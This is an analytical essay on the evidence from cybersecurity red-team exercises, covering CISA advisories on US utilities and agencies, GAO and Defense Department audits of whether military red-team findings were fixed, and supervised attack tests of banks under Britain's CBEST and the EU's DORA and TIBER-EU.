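One organisation from each sector is too few to support the headline of Starks's article, which says that the water sector passed and the government sector failed. Even if the sectors were equally good, and half of all water utilities and half of all government bodies would notice such an attack, the utility would notice and the government body would not in a quarter of randomly chosen pairs. CISA also did not choose this pair at random, since both organisations had asked for a test.

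The comparison also cannot separate CISA's explanations from one another, because the government body had more noise, more SOCs, less authority for its analysts and no escalation procedure, all at the same time. Any one of these could have been decisive, or they may have mattered only in combination. The two attacks also differed in ways unrelated to the defenders. The emails at the government body came from an internal address, which employees and software are more likely to trust, and some of the alerts there had a lower severity rating than those at the utility.

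CISA also knew the results before it looked for the causes. Any two large organisations differ in dozens of ways, and an investigator may be tempted to pick the differences that fit what security professionals already believe. If the government body had detected the red team, someone might have praised the body's several SOCs as independent layers of defence.

WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, gives no budget for either organisation in *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), so its claim that the utility did well "not because of a bigger budget" is unsupported. A utility with staff who can investigate an alert within two minutes may well spend more on security than most. WaterISAC's advice that small utilities learn what is normal and let defenders act quickly is still sensible and cheap.

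CISA could test its explanations fairly easily. It could randomly choose half of the organisations on its waiting list and help them filter their alerts before the attack, help the other half afterwards, and compare how many in each half noticed the attack. The trial would need far more than two organisations, but it would use exercises that CISA runs anyway.

### A federal agency that did not volunteer

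The 2023 exercise avoids one of these problems, because the target had not asked for it. Organisations that worry about their security, or are proud of it, may be more likely to request a test. CISA still had to choose which agency to attack, however. It has legal authority to look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without advance notice to the agency. It calls this type of unannounced exercise SILENTSHIELD, and it published the results of this one in July 2024 as advisory AA24-193A.

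The defenders failed to notice the red team for five months, even though it was not quiet the whole time. After reaching its first objectives, it switched to a wider range of tools, often imitating less skilled attackers, to see whether anybody would react. At one point a fault in one of its programs sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic out of the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify this as unusual.

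CISA blames a "known-bad" approach to detection, in which software looks for file names, file fingerprints and network addresses that earlier attackers have used. The red team avoided using the same ones twice. The alternative is to look for behaviour, such as an account logging in to a server it has never used before, because attackers find their behaviour harder to change. CISA also found that the agency did not collect, keep and analyse its logs well enough. To understand how far the attack had spread, the agency eventually had to combine records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins.

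The unpatched web server is a simpler and more worrying failure. The agency had left the flaw open for three months when the red team used it. The team, from a government body, gave the agency an exact description of this serious flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to fix it. Somebody published ready-made attack code about two weeks after the red team got in, so the agency would have closed the hole first if it had acted on the warning within days. No later stage of the exercise could have made up for this delay.

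The agency also failed to investigate the affected servers thoroughly. CISA criticises this because, in its view, the traces there should have set off a full response. The failure may be partly excusable, since the warning went to the trusted agents, whose job was to keep the exercise secret, and a full investigation would probably have exposed it. But an unknown third party was exploiting the same flaw, so the secrecy may have delayed the discovery of a real intruder. This is a good reason to decide before an exercise when a finding is serious enough to end the secrecy.

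The red team also cracked the weak password of an account at one of the agency's partner organisations. The account had too few rights to be of direct use, but the team used it to find a privileged account at a second partner. It cracked that password too, and moved from the agency's network onto one of the second partner's machines. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder such tests.

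#### The three months of cooperation

During the joint work, the red team proposed new detection rules based on behaviour and showed the defenders how particular attacks had evaded their existing rules. It also reviewed suspicious events with them and identified those that its own attack had caused. This was valuable because any event the red team could not account for might be the work of a real intruder.

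The agency's repairs and the faster responses that CISA reports are among the most concrete improvements in the four advisories. It is less clear how much the attack contributed to them. An agency that has just learned of a five-month intrusion has strong reasons to act, but three months of expert help might have produced many of the same changes without an attack.

CISA also judged the agency's progress against CISA's own priorities and public guidance, and the agency's defenders had practised with the same CISA team that assessed them. Practice against the agency's internal red team had not prepared them for CISA's red team, so a better test would be another unannounced attack a year later by people they had never worked with.

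### Defences that held

The red team got far into all five networks, but the advisories also record a few defences that worked against skilled attackers who were already inside. Knowing which defences worked is useful to anyone deciding what to buy or repair.

The clearest example comes from the exercise that CISA conducted in 2022 and reported in February 2023. The target was a large operator of critical infrastructure with what CISA called a "mature cyber posture". The red team gained lasting access and moved between sites in different places. It then tried and failed to reach a sensitive business system because that system used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to the password. At the water utility in 2026, the red team got into the cloud through an account without this protection.

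The 2022 team also had what CISA describes as a "viable plan" for a second sensitive system, but the exercise ended before it could carry the plan out. A yes-or-no summary would list both systems as "not reached", although only the first had stopped the team. A real intruder would not have had a deadline and could have gone on to attempt the second.

Other defences slowed the red team without stopping it. The federal agency had a system for managing logins that blocked two common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The team got around it by using accounts that the agency had never enrolled in the system, including one whose password was more than eight years old. The team also took full control of a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, but found no passwords there that worked on the Windows part of the network, so it had to break in again by email. CISA thinks that a persistent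 attacker would probably have reached the Windows part eventually by guessing weak passwords.

These observations have an advantage over the comparison of the two SOCs because the same attackers, in the same network and month, got into systems without a particular defence and failed against a system that had it. The systems may have differed in other ways, but far less than two separate organisations do.

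The organisation that CISA described as having a "mature cyber posture" did not detect the attack at any stage, even when the red team tried to provoke a response. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* lists insufficient monitoring of computers and networks among the main reasons. An organisation can have good policies, modern software and strong logins on its most important systems and still fail to notice an intruder. If CISA's description was fair, a general rating of maturity is weak evidence that an organisation can detect an attack.

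### A way in that an earlier tester left behind

Advisory AA24-326A, from November 2024, describes an exercise that a critical infrastructure organisation requested. After its deceptive emails failed, the red team got in through a web shell left over from earlier security testing. A web shell is a script on a web server that lets anyone who can reach it run commands there.

CISA gives two accounts of where the script came from. In the summary, CISA attributes it to a third party's previous security assessment. In the technical account, CISA links it to the organisation's vulnerability disclosure programme, through which outsiders report flaws. Both could be true if an outside researcher uploaded the script to prove that a flaw was real. Either way, someone trying to make the organisation safer had left a way into its systems, and nobody had removed it.

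Starting from the script, the red team compromised a domain controller and a dashboard for industrial equipment (CISA, 2024). The team told the trusted agents about the script at once, which a criminal who found it first would not have done. The earlier test had probably made this organisation easier to attack, because the ordinary way in had already failed, although CISA's team might have found another.

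Security work created an opening at the federal agency too. A scanner regularly logged in to each of the Solaris servers to look for weaknesses. When it needed administrator rights, it called the necessary program by name without giving its full location. The red team exploited this to make the scanner run a different program, and captured the scanner's password. Because the scanner had to inspect everything, the password gave the team unrestricted control of every server in the group. Such scanners often need this kind of access, which makes them attractive targets.

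Red-team exercises can leave an organisation with a lot to clean up. At the water utility, the team re-enabled a disabled account and added a secret to an application that could read everyone's email. It also obtained the key for forging login tickets, which stays valid until the utility changes it. At the federal agency, the team installed remote-control programs, set up tasks that would restart them and altered firewall rules. It deliberately kept the logs so that the defenders could reconstruct the attack and learn from it, but this makes a careful clean-up more important.

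None of this shows that testing does more harm than good. CISA documents one forgotten web shell, which is not enough to estimate how often testers leave such things behind. The rate is hard to measure because these leftovers usually come to light only when another tester or an attacker finds them. But guarding against them is cheap compared with the exercise. The red team can list every file, account, password and setting it adds or changes, and somebody outside the team can check afterwards that each is gone or restored. An organisation should apply the same rule to outsiders who report flaws through its disclosure programme, though this is harder because it did not hire them and may not know what they uploaded.

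### Which exercises become public

Five exercises would be a small sample even if CISA had chosen the organisations at random. The red team got deep into all five networks, which gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the true success rate of 0.05^(1/5), or about 55 per cent. The exercise at the water utility could also be counted as a failure, because the defenders removed every foothold that the team had gained on its own. The success rate would then be four out of five, and the lower bound would fall to about 34 per cent.

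The sample was filtered in at least two ways. First, organisations normally have to request an assessment. Starks describes the process behind the 2026 exercises as voluntary and by request, and the 2024 target had also requested its test. This could bias the results in either direction. An organisation that requests a test may take security more seriously than most, in which case the typical organisation is even easier to attack, or it may already suspect that something is wrong.

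The second filter is publication. CISA issued its first such advisory in 2023 and, as Starks notes, has issued few since. It publishes them to teach lessons, and an exercise in which the red team achieved nothing in three months would give it little to report. The two exercises of 2026 were worth publishing together because their results differed so much. If both SOCs had failed, or both had succeeded, CISA might not have published them. CISA also prepares advisories with the organisations concerned, and an organisation that did badly has a reason to be reluctant, even if the advisory doesn't name it.

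This second filter probably exaggerates the red team's success, though nobody can say by how much without knowing the results of the unpublished exercises. CISA could largely solve the problem without identifying anyone by publishing each year how many exercises it ran, how many times the team reached its goals without help, and how many exercises defenders detected.

One remark in the 2026 advisory shows how useful such totals would be. Neither organisation had set rules for how accounts used by programs rather than people could log in to Microsoft's cloud. According to Expert Insights, CISA says its red team has never seen an organisation use this control in its assessments. That statement covers unpublished exercises as well as published ones, so it is better evidence of a widespread weakness than the findings at these two organisations. It would be stronger evidence if CISA had given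 the number of assessments.

The advisories also contain little information about what happened after the exercises. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, writes that CISA gave each organisation a detailed report of its findings after the 2026 exercises, but does not mention any repairs or a retest. The exception is the federal agency, where CISA stayed for three months to help. The US military provides better evidence on whether organisations fix what red teams find, because its auditors have gone back to check.

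It is also unclear how many exercises CISA can still run. In 2025 news outlets reported that contractors, some of them on its red team, had left after the agency ended their contracts. CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team but had ended contracts to save money and remove duplication. It said that no CISA employee had lost a job and that the team's work continued "without interruption". These accounts can both be true, because contractors are not employees. The team could still be doing less work than before, but CISA gave no figures in its statement for staff or exercises before and after the cuts. CISA published so few of its exercises even before the cuts that the 21-month gap between its advisories of November 2024 and August 2026 is not good evidence of a decline.

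## US military red teams and whether their findings are fixed

The US Defense Department has its own red teams, and two auditors have checked whether their findings were fixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) audits the department from within. Unlike CISA, neither is assessing its own exercises, because neither runs the attacks. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gives a more favourable account. It oversees the testing of new weapons and also pays for red teams to attack military commands during exercises.

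### What testers did to new weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed reports of tests that military teams carried out between 2012 and 2017, mostly on weapons in the later stages of development. Nearly every major programme tested had weaknesses that an enemy could have used to stop the weapon doing its job. The tests resembled red-team exercises against a single system because they examined detection and response as well as prevention. If the operators failed to notice an attack, the testers told them about it and watched how they responded.

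Several weapon systems used commercial or free software whose default password had not been changed, so testers looked it up on the internet. On another system, an ordinary user could read an administrator's password because internal messages were unencrypted. One team took over the operators' screens, and another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, since a determined attacker could spend months on the same password.

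The operators seldom noticed the teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. One system's intrusion alarm did react to the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team forced a different system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

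GAO withholds the weapons' names and warns that its examples do not apply to all of them, so the examples can't be used to calculate rates. Programmes also had a chance to fix the weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

### Were the tests unrealistic?

Many officials in charge of weapon programmes told GAO that their systems were secure. Some had never had their systems' cybersecurity tested and relied on the protective measures they had installed. Others had seen test results but doubted them because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that real attackers have no deadline and far more money than testers do. They argued that giving testers inside information makes up for the months an enemy could spend collecting it.

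The officials' objection doesn't apply to attacks that did not need the extra help. An attacker can look up a default password without design documents and scan a system without inside knowledge. Scanning alone shut down parts of some weapons and forced one team to stop its test for safety reasons. DOT&E's annual report for 2014 likewise traced many weaknesses to weak passwords, outdated software and unnecessary network services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Operators also left their logs unread, which the extra help can't explain.

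It is stronger when it concerns access. A default password is useless to somebody who can't reach the login screen, and a ship's weapon may be hard to reach from abroad. One system in GAO's review kept out remote attackers, but not authorised users or people who could get physically close, such as a visitor touring a ship. GAO doesn't say where the testers started in most of its examples, so it is unclear how many of the attacks a foreign hacker could have repeated.

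The officials also overlooked the limits on the testers. Most teams had a few days to a few weeks, and one had only 41 hours. The department ranks attackers as nascent, limited, moderate or advanced, and the teams generally used methods from the first three levels. One team could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon relied on. Such limits can make a team miss weaknesses but don't cast doubt on the ones it exploits, so GAO's findings of weak security are more reliable than findings of strong security from the same tests would have been.

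### One weakness fixed out of twenty

One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. The team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system again. Programme officials said that they had identified a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error. On another system, testers exploited 10 weaknesses that earlier assessments had reported.

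The 5 per cent remediation rate is alarming, but GAO chose the case as an illustration and does not say how typical it was. Weapons are harder to repair than office computers. One programme was supposed to install software updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months because a fault in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only when they return to specific locations. These are good reasons for slow repairs, but the officials in GAO's example did not cite them to explain why 19 weaknesses remained open.

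To find out how common such cases were, the DoD inspector general (DoD OIG) announced an audit in January 2020 of whether the department had fixed, reduced or formally accepted the weaknesses that testers had found in new weapons and other purchases. It cancelled the audit that October because of the pandemic, according to DoD OIG's *Termination of the Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020).

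### Two audits, eight years apart

DoD OIG completed two audits of the department's red teams. The first, *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), covered teams from the Army, Navy, Air Force and NSA. The organisations they had attacked, which included two aircraft-carrier strike groups and an air base, had not effectively corrected or reduced 15 of 59 weaknesses, so they had dealt with about 75 per cent. That is far better than 1 in 20, though six organisations are too few to give a rate for the whole department.

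All six had failed to track or report weaknesses properly, which may be the more serious finding. A commander can sensibly leave a weakness open if repairing it would ground aircraft or cost too much. The department's rules require the weakness to be recorded in a "plan of action and milestones", a list of known problems with a date for dealing with each. Without the list, nobody can tell whether the commander accepted a risk or it was forgotten.

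The red teams were partly to blame, because they did not always write up their findings. The Air Force team left 14 of its 28 findings out of its report to the air base because the team's commander did not consider them significant. One of these was that the base had stored secret information on a network not meant for it. A remediation rate based on that report would have left out half of the team's findings. The Air Force team also wrote no report after attacking a military headquarters in Kansas, because its commander thought a briefing was sufficient.

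The Navy team gave two strike groups a standard set of recommendations that did not match the findings. Its commander said that earlier assessments had found similar problems, so a template was more efficient. But if the same problems kept coming back, the earlier recommendations had probably not worked, and the Navy needed to find out why.

Few people outside the tested organisations saw the reports. The Army and Air Force teams had agreed not to release them, and the Navy team treated its reports as internal. Confidentiality may make commanders more willing to invite a red team, but it also prevented anyone from comparing the reports to find weaknesses common to the whole department.

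The second audit, DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), re-examined the earlier weaknesses and added newer ones from exercises and weapon tests. It found that the department still did not consistently fix weaknesses or list the ones it had left open. The public summary omits how many weaknesses the department fixed, partly fixed or did not fix. These totals would help an enemy far less than the details of an open weakness would, and the department had published the total in 2012.

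The summary still includes figures for one command because they appear in its reply to the auditors. US Southern Command, which directs American forces in Latin America and the Caribbean, sent screenshots, policies and procedures documenting its efforts to mitigate 19 of 41 weaknesses (46 per cent). The actual remediation rate may differ, because a screenshot shows only that a setting was correct on one computer on one day, and the summary mentions no retest. Southern Command may also have fixed some of the other 22 weaknesses without documenting it.

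The 2020 audit made 14 recommendations and closed one immediately. In June 2026 DoD OIG still listed four as open. One is that Southern Command rank its remaining weaknesses by risk, fix the worst, and put any it can't fix immediately into a plan. The other three are that the department work out how many red teams it needs and how to staff them, set training standards, and identify the basic tools the teams require. An open recommendation means that the auditors have not accepted the work as finished, though the weaknesses themselves may have been fixed.

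### Why findings stay open

The organisations in the 2012 audit left weaknesses open or unreported for several reasons. Some wrongly assumed that somebody had already fixed the problem, and some had never heard of it. Others had no money for the repair, found the relevant policy hard to enforce, or did not think they had to report the weakness. Some could not work out a solution, which was the only mainly technical reason.

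The causes in 2020 were similar. Parts of the department had not worked out how a weakness could affect their missions, had not set priorities for spending on repairs, or had not passed the red team's report to the people who could act on it. No organisation in the department was responsible for making sure that the reports were acted on.

These causes limit how much a better red team would help. Suppose a base can repair 10 weaknesses a year and its red team reports 20. If a more skilled team reports 30, the base still repairs 10, and the number of reported weaknesses left open rises from 10 to 20. The extra findings can still improve security if they include worse problems than the original 20 and the base repairs those first. But this requires somebody to rank the weaknesses by the harm they could do, which is one of the steps the auditors found missing.

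Money for repairs may be hard to find, but the other remedies are fairly cheap. A base can give each finding an owner and a date, as the ECB asks of banks, and have somebody else check the result. These steps would have revealed which repairs people only assumed had happened, though they would not have supplied the missing funds.

### The claim that commands "almost always" improve

DOT&E's account of its exercises is much more optimistic. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers the fiscal year to September 2023, states that commands "almost always demonstrate improved network and mission assurance" in later assessments. It attributes this to the recommendations that come with every assessment. Congress established the programme in fiscal 2003. In 2023, the programme assessed four of the armed services and nine combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct US forces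 in a region or for a purpose such as transport.

DOT&E has some evidence for the claim. At several commands, the outer defences were better than in earlier years, and the defenders reacted faster and more often stopped the red team before it reached its objectives. Some well-defended parts of the networks had been through several rounds of assessment and improvement. According to MeriTalk, an earlier DOT&E report also found that red teams sometimes had more trouble getting in. But in 2023 the red teams were still generally successful once inside, so the progress was mainly in keeping them out.

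The data that would support "almost always" are not public. DOT&E writes a classified report on each assessment, and its public account omits how many commands it assessed more than once, how many of those improved, and by how much. DOT&E does enough assessments for a total to be meaningful, and its *Cyber Assessment Program* reports 45 for fiscal 2021 alone.

The definition of improvement also matters. Suppose an assessor rates five aspects of a command's defences, and each has an even chance of looking better than last year by luck. If the aspects vary independently, the chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If a better rating on any one aspect counted as improvement, a command that hadn't changed would "almost always" show some. DOT&E may well use a stricter standard, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

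Even if the improvement is real, the exercises may not have caused it. The department was also introducing "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting whoever is already inside. DOT&E credits this with some of the good results. DOT&E also found that defenders with more resources and training tended to do better. A command that received new software and more staff between two assessments might have improved without a red team.

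The attackers also changed. DOT&E reports that the department's red teams had lost many experienced members over several years, so some commands may have done better because they faced weaker opponents. But DOT&E was also developing new attacks and giving the red teams better tools, which would have made later tests harder. The defenders may have improved less or more than the results suggest. DOT&E could reduce this uncertainty by repeating a fixed set of the previous year's attacks alongside new ones. Stopping the old attacks would show that a command had made repairs, and stopping the new ones would suggest that its defenders had improved in general. Showing that the exercises caused the improvement would again require a comparison with untested commands.

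DOT&E's claim does not contradict the audits. A command could fix 19 of 41 weaknesses, do better the next year and still have 22 that attackers could use. DOT&E assessed Southern Command in fiscal 2023, so a classified report on its defences exists from three years after the follow-up audit. Publishing even the number of old weaknesses still open would show whether DOT&E's claim and the audits are consistent.

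### Short exercises and weak imitations of the enemy

A typical exercise or test lasts one or two weeks, while a foreign intelligence service can wait for years. If a team has a 2 per cent chance of getting in each day, its chance over ten days is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, and over 180 days it is 97 per cent. The daily chance won't stay constant in practice, but a network that looks safe in a ten-day exercise may offer little protection against a patient attacker. DOT&E considers a persistent enemy highly likely to get past any outer defence eventually. This makes the improvement it reports less valuable, since the red teams were still succeeding once inside.

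DOT&E's answer is what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which red teams stay on military networks for much longer, so they can scout quietly, gain privileges and choose when to attack. In 2023 one such operation lasted about six months and involved three red teams at Indo-Pacific Command, Transportation Command and some of their subordinate organisations. The teams then passed their access to the attackers in the commands' exercises. This makes those exercises more realistic, because a real enemy would probably have got in before a war began. But it also turns them into assumed-breach exercises, so their results are not comparable with those of short exercises that start outside the network.

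Longer operations also need more people, and the red teams were already short-staffed. The department had ten accredited red teams in September 2019, and the follow-up audit found they could not meet all requests for their services. In its report for fiscal 2022, DOT&E warned that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to test against red teams portraying foreign states. A year later it said recovering from the loss of experienced staff would take many years, partly because private companies pay more. Persistent operations nonetheless supported seven commands in 2023, and DOT&E intended to eventually offer them to every command each year.

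Intelligence about the most capable foreign attackers is often so highly classified that exercise planners can't fully use it. Defenders may therefore never practise against the methods they would face in a war. The department also moved secret data to commercial cloud services that it couldn't test independently, because the providers limited access. Exercises that leave out these services may miss the easiest route to the data.

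The red teams don't always need advanced methods, however. In 2023 they delivered cyberattacks by radio, and DOT&E reports that relatively simple attacks of this kind critically disrupted missions. These results are worrying even if the teams imitated a foreign state poorly.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has the most recent figures on new weapons. Of the 12 systems whose survivability DOT&E assessed that year, 6 were survivable, meaning able to withstand the attacks they would face in combat, compared with 40 of 132 (30 per cent) over the previous nine years. The rise may be due to chance, because a group of 12 would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight even if the true share were still 30 per cent. The weapons also differ from year to year, and survivability covers threats such as missiles as well as cyberattacks.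 Of the other six systems, DOT&E judged four not survivable and two only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. The figures do not measure how many findings from earlier tests the programmes had fixed.

In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office that produces these figures to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO's review of the cuts. That review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the reorganisation simplified some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons might reach the forces with problems nobody had recorded. A halt to work on one support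 contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Staff who have lost most of their colleagues have a reason to emphasise the damage, but they also know best which tests they no longer have time to examine. The effect on cybersecurity is hard to judge from the overall numbers. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office created new units for cyber and space and filled them faster than most of its other posts. GAO also counted the posts of people who oversee tests, and the red teams that carry out the attacks work elsewhere in the department.

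Those red teams are also still short of people. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E asks for more trained members and for expertise in cloud systems, artificial intelligence and radio links. It also plans to study which skills the department's testing workforce lost in the recent cuts. According to the report, the red-team review and plan that Congress requested are complete. Three months after the report, the inspector general's recommendations on the teams' staffing, training and tools were still open.

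## Supervised attack tests of banks in Britain and the European Union

Auditors found that nobody at the US Defense Department was responsible for making sure that red teams' reports led to repairs. By contrast, financial authorities in Britain and the European Union can order a large bank to undergo a threat-led penetration test, a red-team exercise under official supervision, and then monitor the repairs. Britain's scheme, CBEST, began in 2014. The ECB published its equivalent, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and since January 2025 an EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such tests.

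### How a British test works

The Bank of England runs CBEST with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm takes a test when its supervisors ask for one as part of their regular cycle, when it volunteers, or when the regulators want to check its repairs after a real incident. The whole project usually lasts 9 to 12 months. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* suggests about 6 weeks for preparation, 10 for intelligence, 14 for the attack and 4 for closing the test.

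The regulators begin by naming the business services whose failure would do the most harm to customers or the financial system. The bank proposes a list of the computer systems that support these services, and the bank and the regulators agree on what the red team should try to do to each system. A small "control group" of trusted agents manages the test for the bank. It usually includes only one expert for each system, and the regulators must approve every new member. Nobody else at the bank, including the SOC, should know about the test.

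The bank then hires two accredited companies. One supplies threat intelligence by working out which criminals, foreign states or disloyal employees might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. The bank gives this company inside information about its systems to save time. If the company discovers a serious vulnerability, it must immediately tell the trusted agents, who may fix it. The red team can still simulate an attack that uses the vulnerability. This rule is sensible because the bank doesn't have to leave customers exposed to make the test realistic.

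The other company provides the red team, which attacks the bank's live systems and usually reports to the trusted agents and the regulators every week. If the team makes slow progress, the trusted agents can give it a "leg-up", such as access to the next system, with the regulators' agreement. The team must record this help in its report. Otherwise, a supervisor could blame the defenders for an intrusion they had stopped, as could have happened with CISA's water utility.

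The supervisors see the intelligence reports, the attack plan and the test report. They also receive the red team's assessment of how well the defenders detected and responded to the attack, which the bank can't vet beforehand. The red team also gives its opinion on what it could have achieved with more time and money. But the bank removes personal data and technical details, such as server names, from the reports it sends, so a supervisor may learn that the team stole an administrator's password but not which machine it was on.

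After the test, the bank drafts a remediation plan and revises it with the regulators. Supervisors then track the repairs for 6 to 12 months, or longer if necessary, while the bank sends them updates and formally confirms each completed repair. This is much stricter than the follow-up the US auditors found, but the confirmation comes from the bank itself, and the guide's rules for this stage don't require a retest. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the latest yearly summary of findings, sets no new requirements but advises banks to check both that repairs have been made and that they work. It also recommends involving risk managers and internal auditors.

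### What European law requires

Under Articles 26 and 27 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the firms that the authorities select must take a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The authorities can change this interval for a particular firm. Each test must take place on live systems and cover several or all of the firm's critical functions. A technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), lists the firms that must normally take part:

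- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, and members of their groups
- payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and electronic-money firms that passed either that threshold or €40 billion of electronic money outstanding
- central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers
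- electronic trading venues with the largest market share in their country or more than 5 per cent of turnover in the EU
- insurers that exceed several thresholds, including €1.5 billion in yearly premiums.

An authority can exempt a firm on this list if its importance or level of risk doesn't justify a test, and can add other firms.

The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, compared with one or two weeks for a typical US military exercise. If the red team has a 2 per cent chance of getting in each day, as in the earlier military example, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting in over 84 days. But the team must carry out at least three attack scenarios. If it runs three in sequence for 28 days each, its chance of getting in is only 43 per cent for each scenario. This is one reason the European rules allow leg-ups.

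The test does not have to stay secret for all 12 weeks. If an attack threatens to damage data or disrupt important services, the bank may, as a last resort and with the authority's approval, continue it as a limited purple-team exercise. That time counts towards the minimum, so a supervisor can't tell from the length of the attack phase alone how long the defenders had to notice the attack.

After every test, the red and blue teams must hold a separate purple-team exercise. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, they must replay what each of them did, then work together on the weaknesses they found and on anything they couldn't test earlier. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* reports that the ECB also made this exercise mandatory in its own framework, TIBER-EU, when it revised it in 2025. The requirement is probably one of the most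 useful in the scheme, since the clearest improvements that CISA reported at any organisation came during three months of joint work with the defenders.

Two other rules address problems seen in the American exercises. Red teams must remove their backdoors and other malware, and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. This should prevent cases like the one in which CISA's team entered an organisation through a forgotten web shell. The bank's repair plan must also state, for each finding, the risk of leaving it unrepaired. A supervisor can then ask whether the managers have accepted this risk, which the Pentagon's records often left unclear.

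The plan may not arrive until more than four months after the attack ended. The blue team has ten weeks to write its report, and the bank has another eight weeks to submit the plan once the authority has confirmed that both teams' reports are complete. That delay is reasonable for rebuilding part of a network, but a bank should install a missing security update within days, without waiting for the plan.

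The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests of the largest banks in the euro area, although it may hand daily oversight to a national team. Its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) allows the ECB to stop a test that breaks the rules, order the bank to repeat it, or refuse to issue the attestation that closes it. The attestation must give the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to state whether the red team reached its goals, so a bank whose defences failed completely can receive one.

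### The same weaknesses in three yearly reports

British regulators have published yearly summaries of the CBEST findings since 2023. The latest covers 13 tests, in which the red teams successfully used 469 "tactics", or about 36 per test. This figure is hard to interpret because the Bank of England doesn't say whether a tactic that works on two machines counts twice. It also doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

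The descriptions of the weaknesses are more informative. The table compares them with those in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* and *2024 CBEST Thematic*.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or badly stored passwords | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more rights than they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too few barriers inside the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure or inconsistent settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
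| Gaps in monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful information exposed in public, for example in job descriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Important systems without multifactor authentication | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Poor protection of stored data | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Helpdesks that don't check callers' identities | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Six of the nine weaknesses appear every year, and the regulators had already called weak corporate networks "a recurring issue" in 2023. CISA's red team exploited the same weaknesses at American government bodies and utilities. The banks' red teams imitated foreign states and organised criminals, but often needed only passwords left in a spreadsheet.

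The 2025 list of exploited weaknesses doesn't include missing multifactor authentication. This might be progress, but the regulators still recommend the measure and don't claim that firms have solved the problem. Findings may also repeat partly because of how the regulators write the reports. The description of poor network monitoring in 2025 is almost word for word the same as in 2024. Like the US Navy team's standard recommendations, a reused description may be accurate but hide differences between one year's tests and the next.

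### Are banks failing to learn?

One explanation is that lessons don't spread within a bank or from one bank to another. The regulators lean towards this view, and warn in the 2025 report that quick repairs often don't fix underlying causes such as a poor inventory of systems or weak control over suppliers. For example, a bank may delete an exposed password file, but its staff may create another the following week.

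The other explanation is that each year's red teams attack different banks. A test and its repairs can easily take more than 18 months, so few banks are likely to appear in two reports in a row. Suppose that there are 39 banks, that regulators test 13 each year, and that 60 per cent of the banks leave passwords in shared files until a test leads them to fix the problem permanently. The red teams would find the problem at about eight banks in each of the first three years, the same number as if no bank ever fixed it. It would disappear from the reports only in the fourth year, when the first 13 banks took their second test.

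The reports would also be slow to show an improvement across the industry, because the regulators don't state how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. If the share of banks with exposed passwords fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance of finding at least one bank with exposed passwords among 13 would still be 1 − 0.7¹³, or 99 per cent, so the weakness could stay on the list.

A questionnaire, separate from the attacks themselves, suggests that the mix of firms matters. Tested firms rate their own ability to collect and use threat intelligence, and the intelligence company checks their answers. In 2024 the daily work of producing intelligence was among their lowest-scoring areas, but in 2025 most firms rated it as their strongest. It is more likely that different firms took part, or that firms judged themselves differently, than that an entire industry improved this much in a year.

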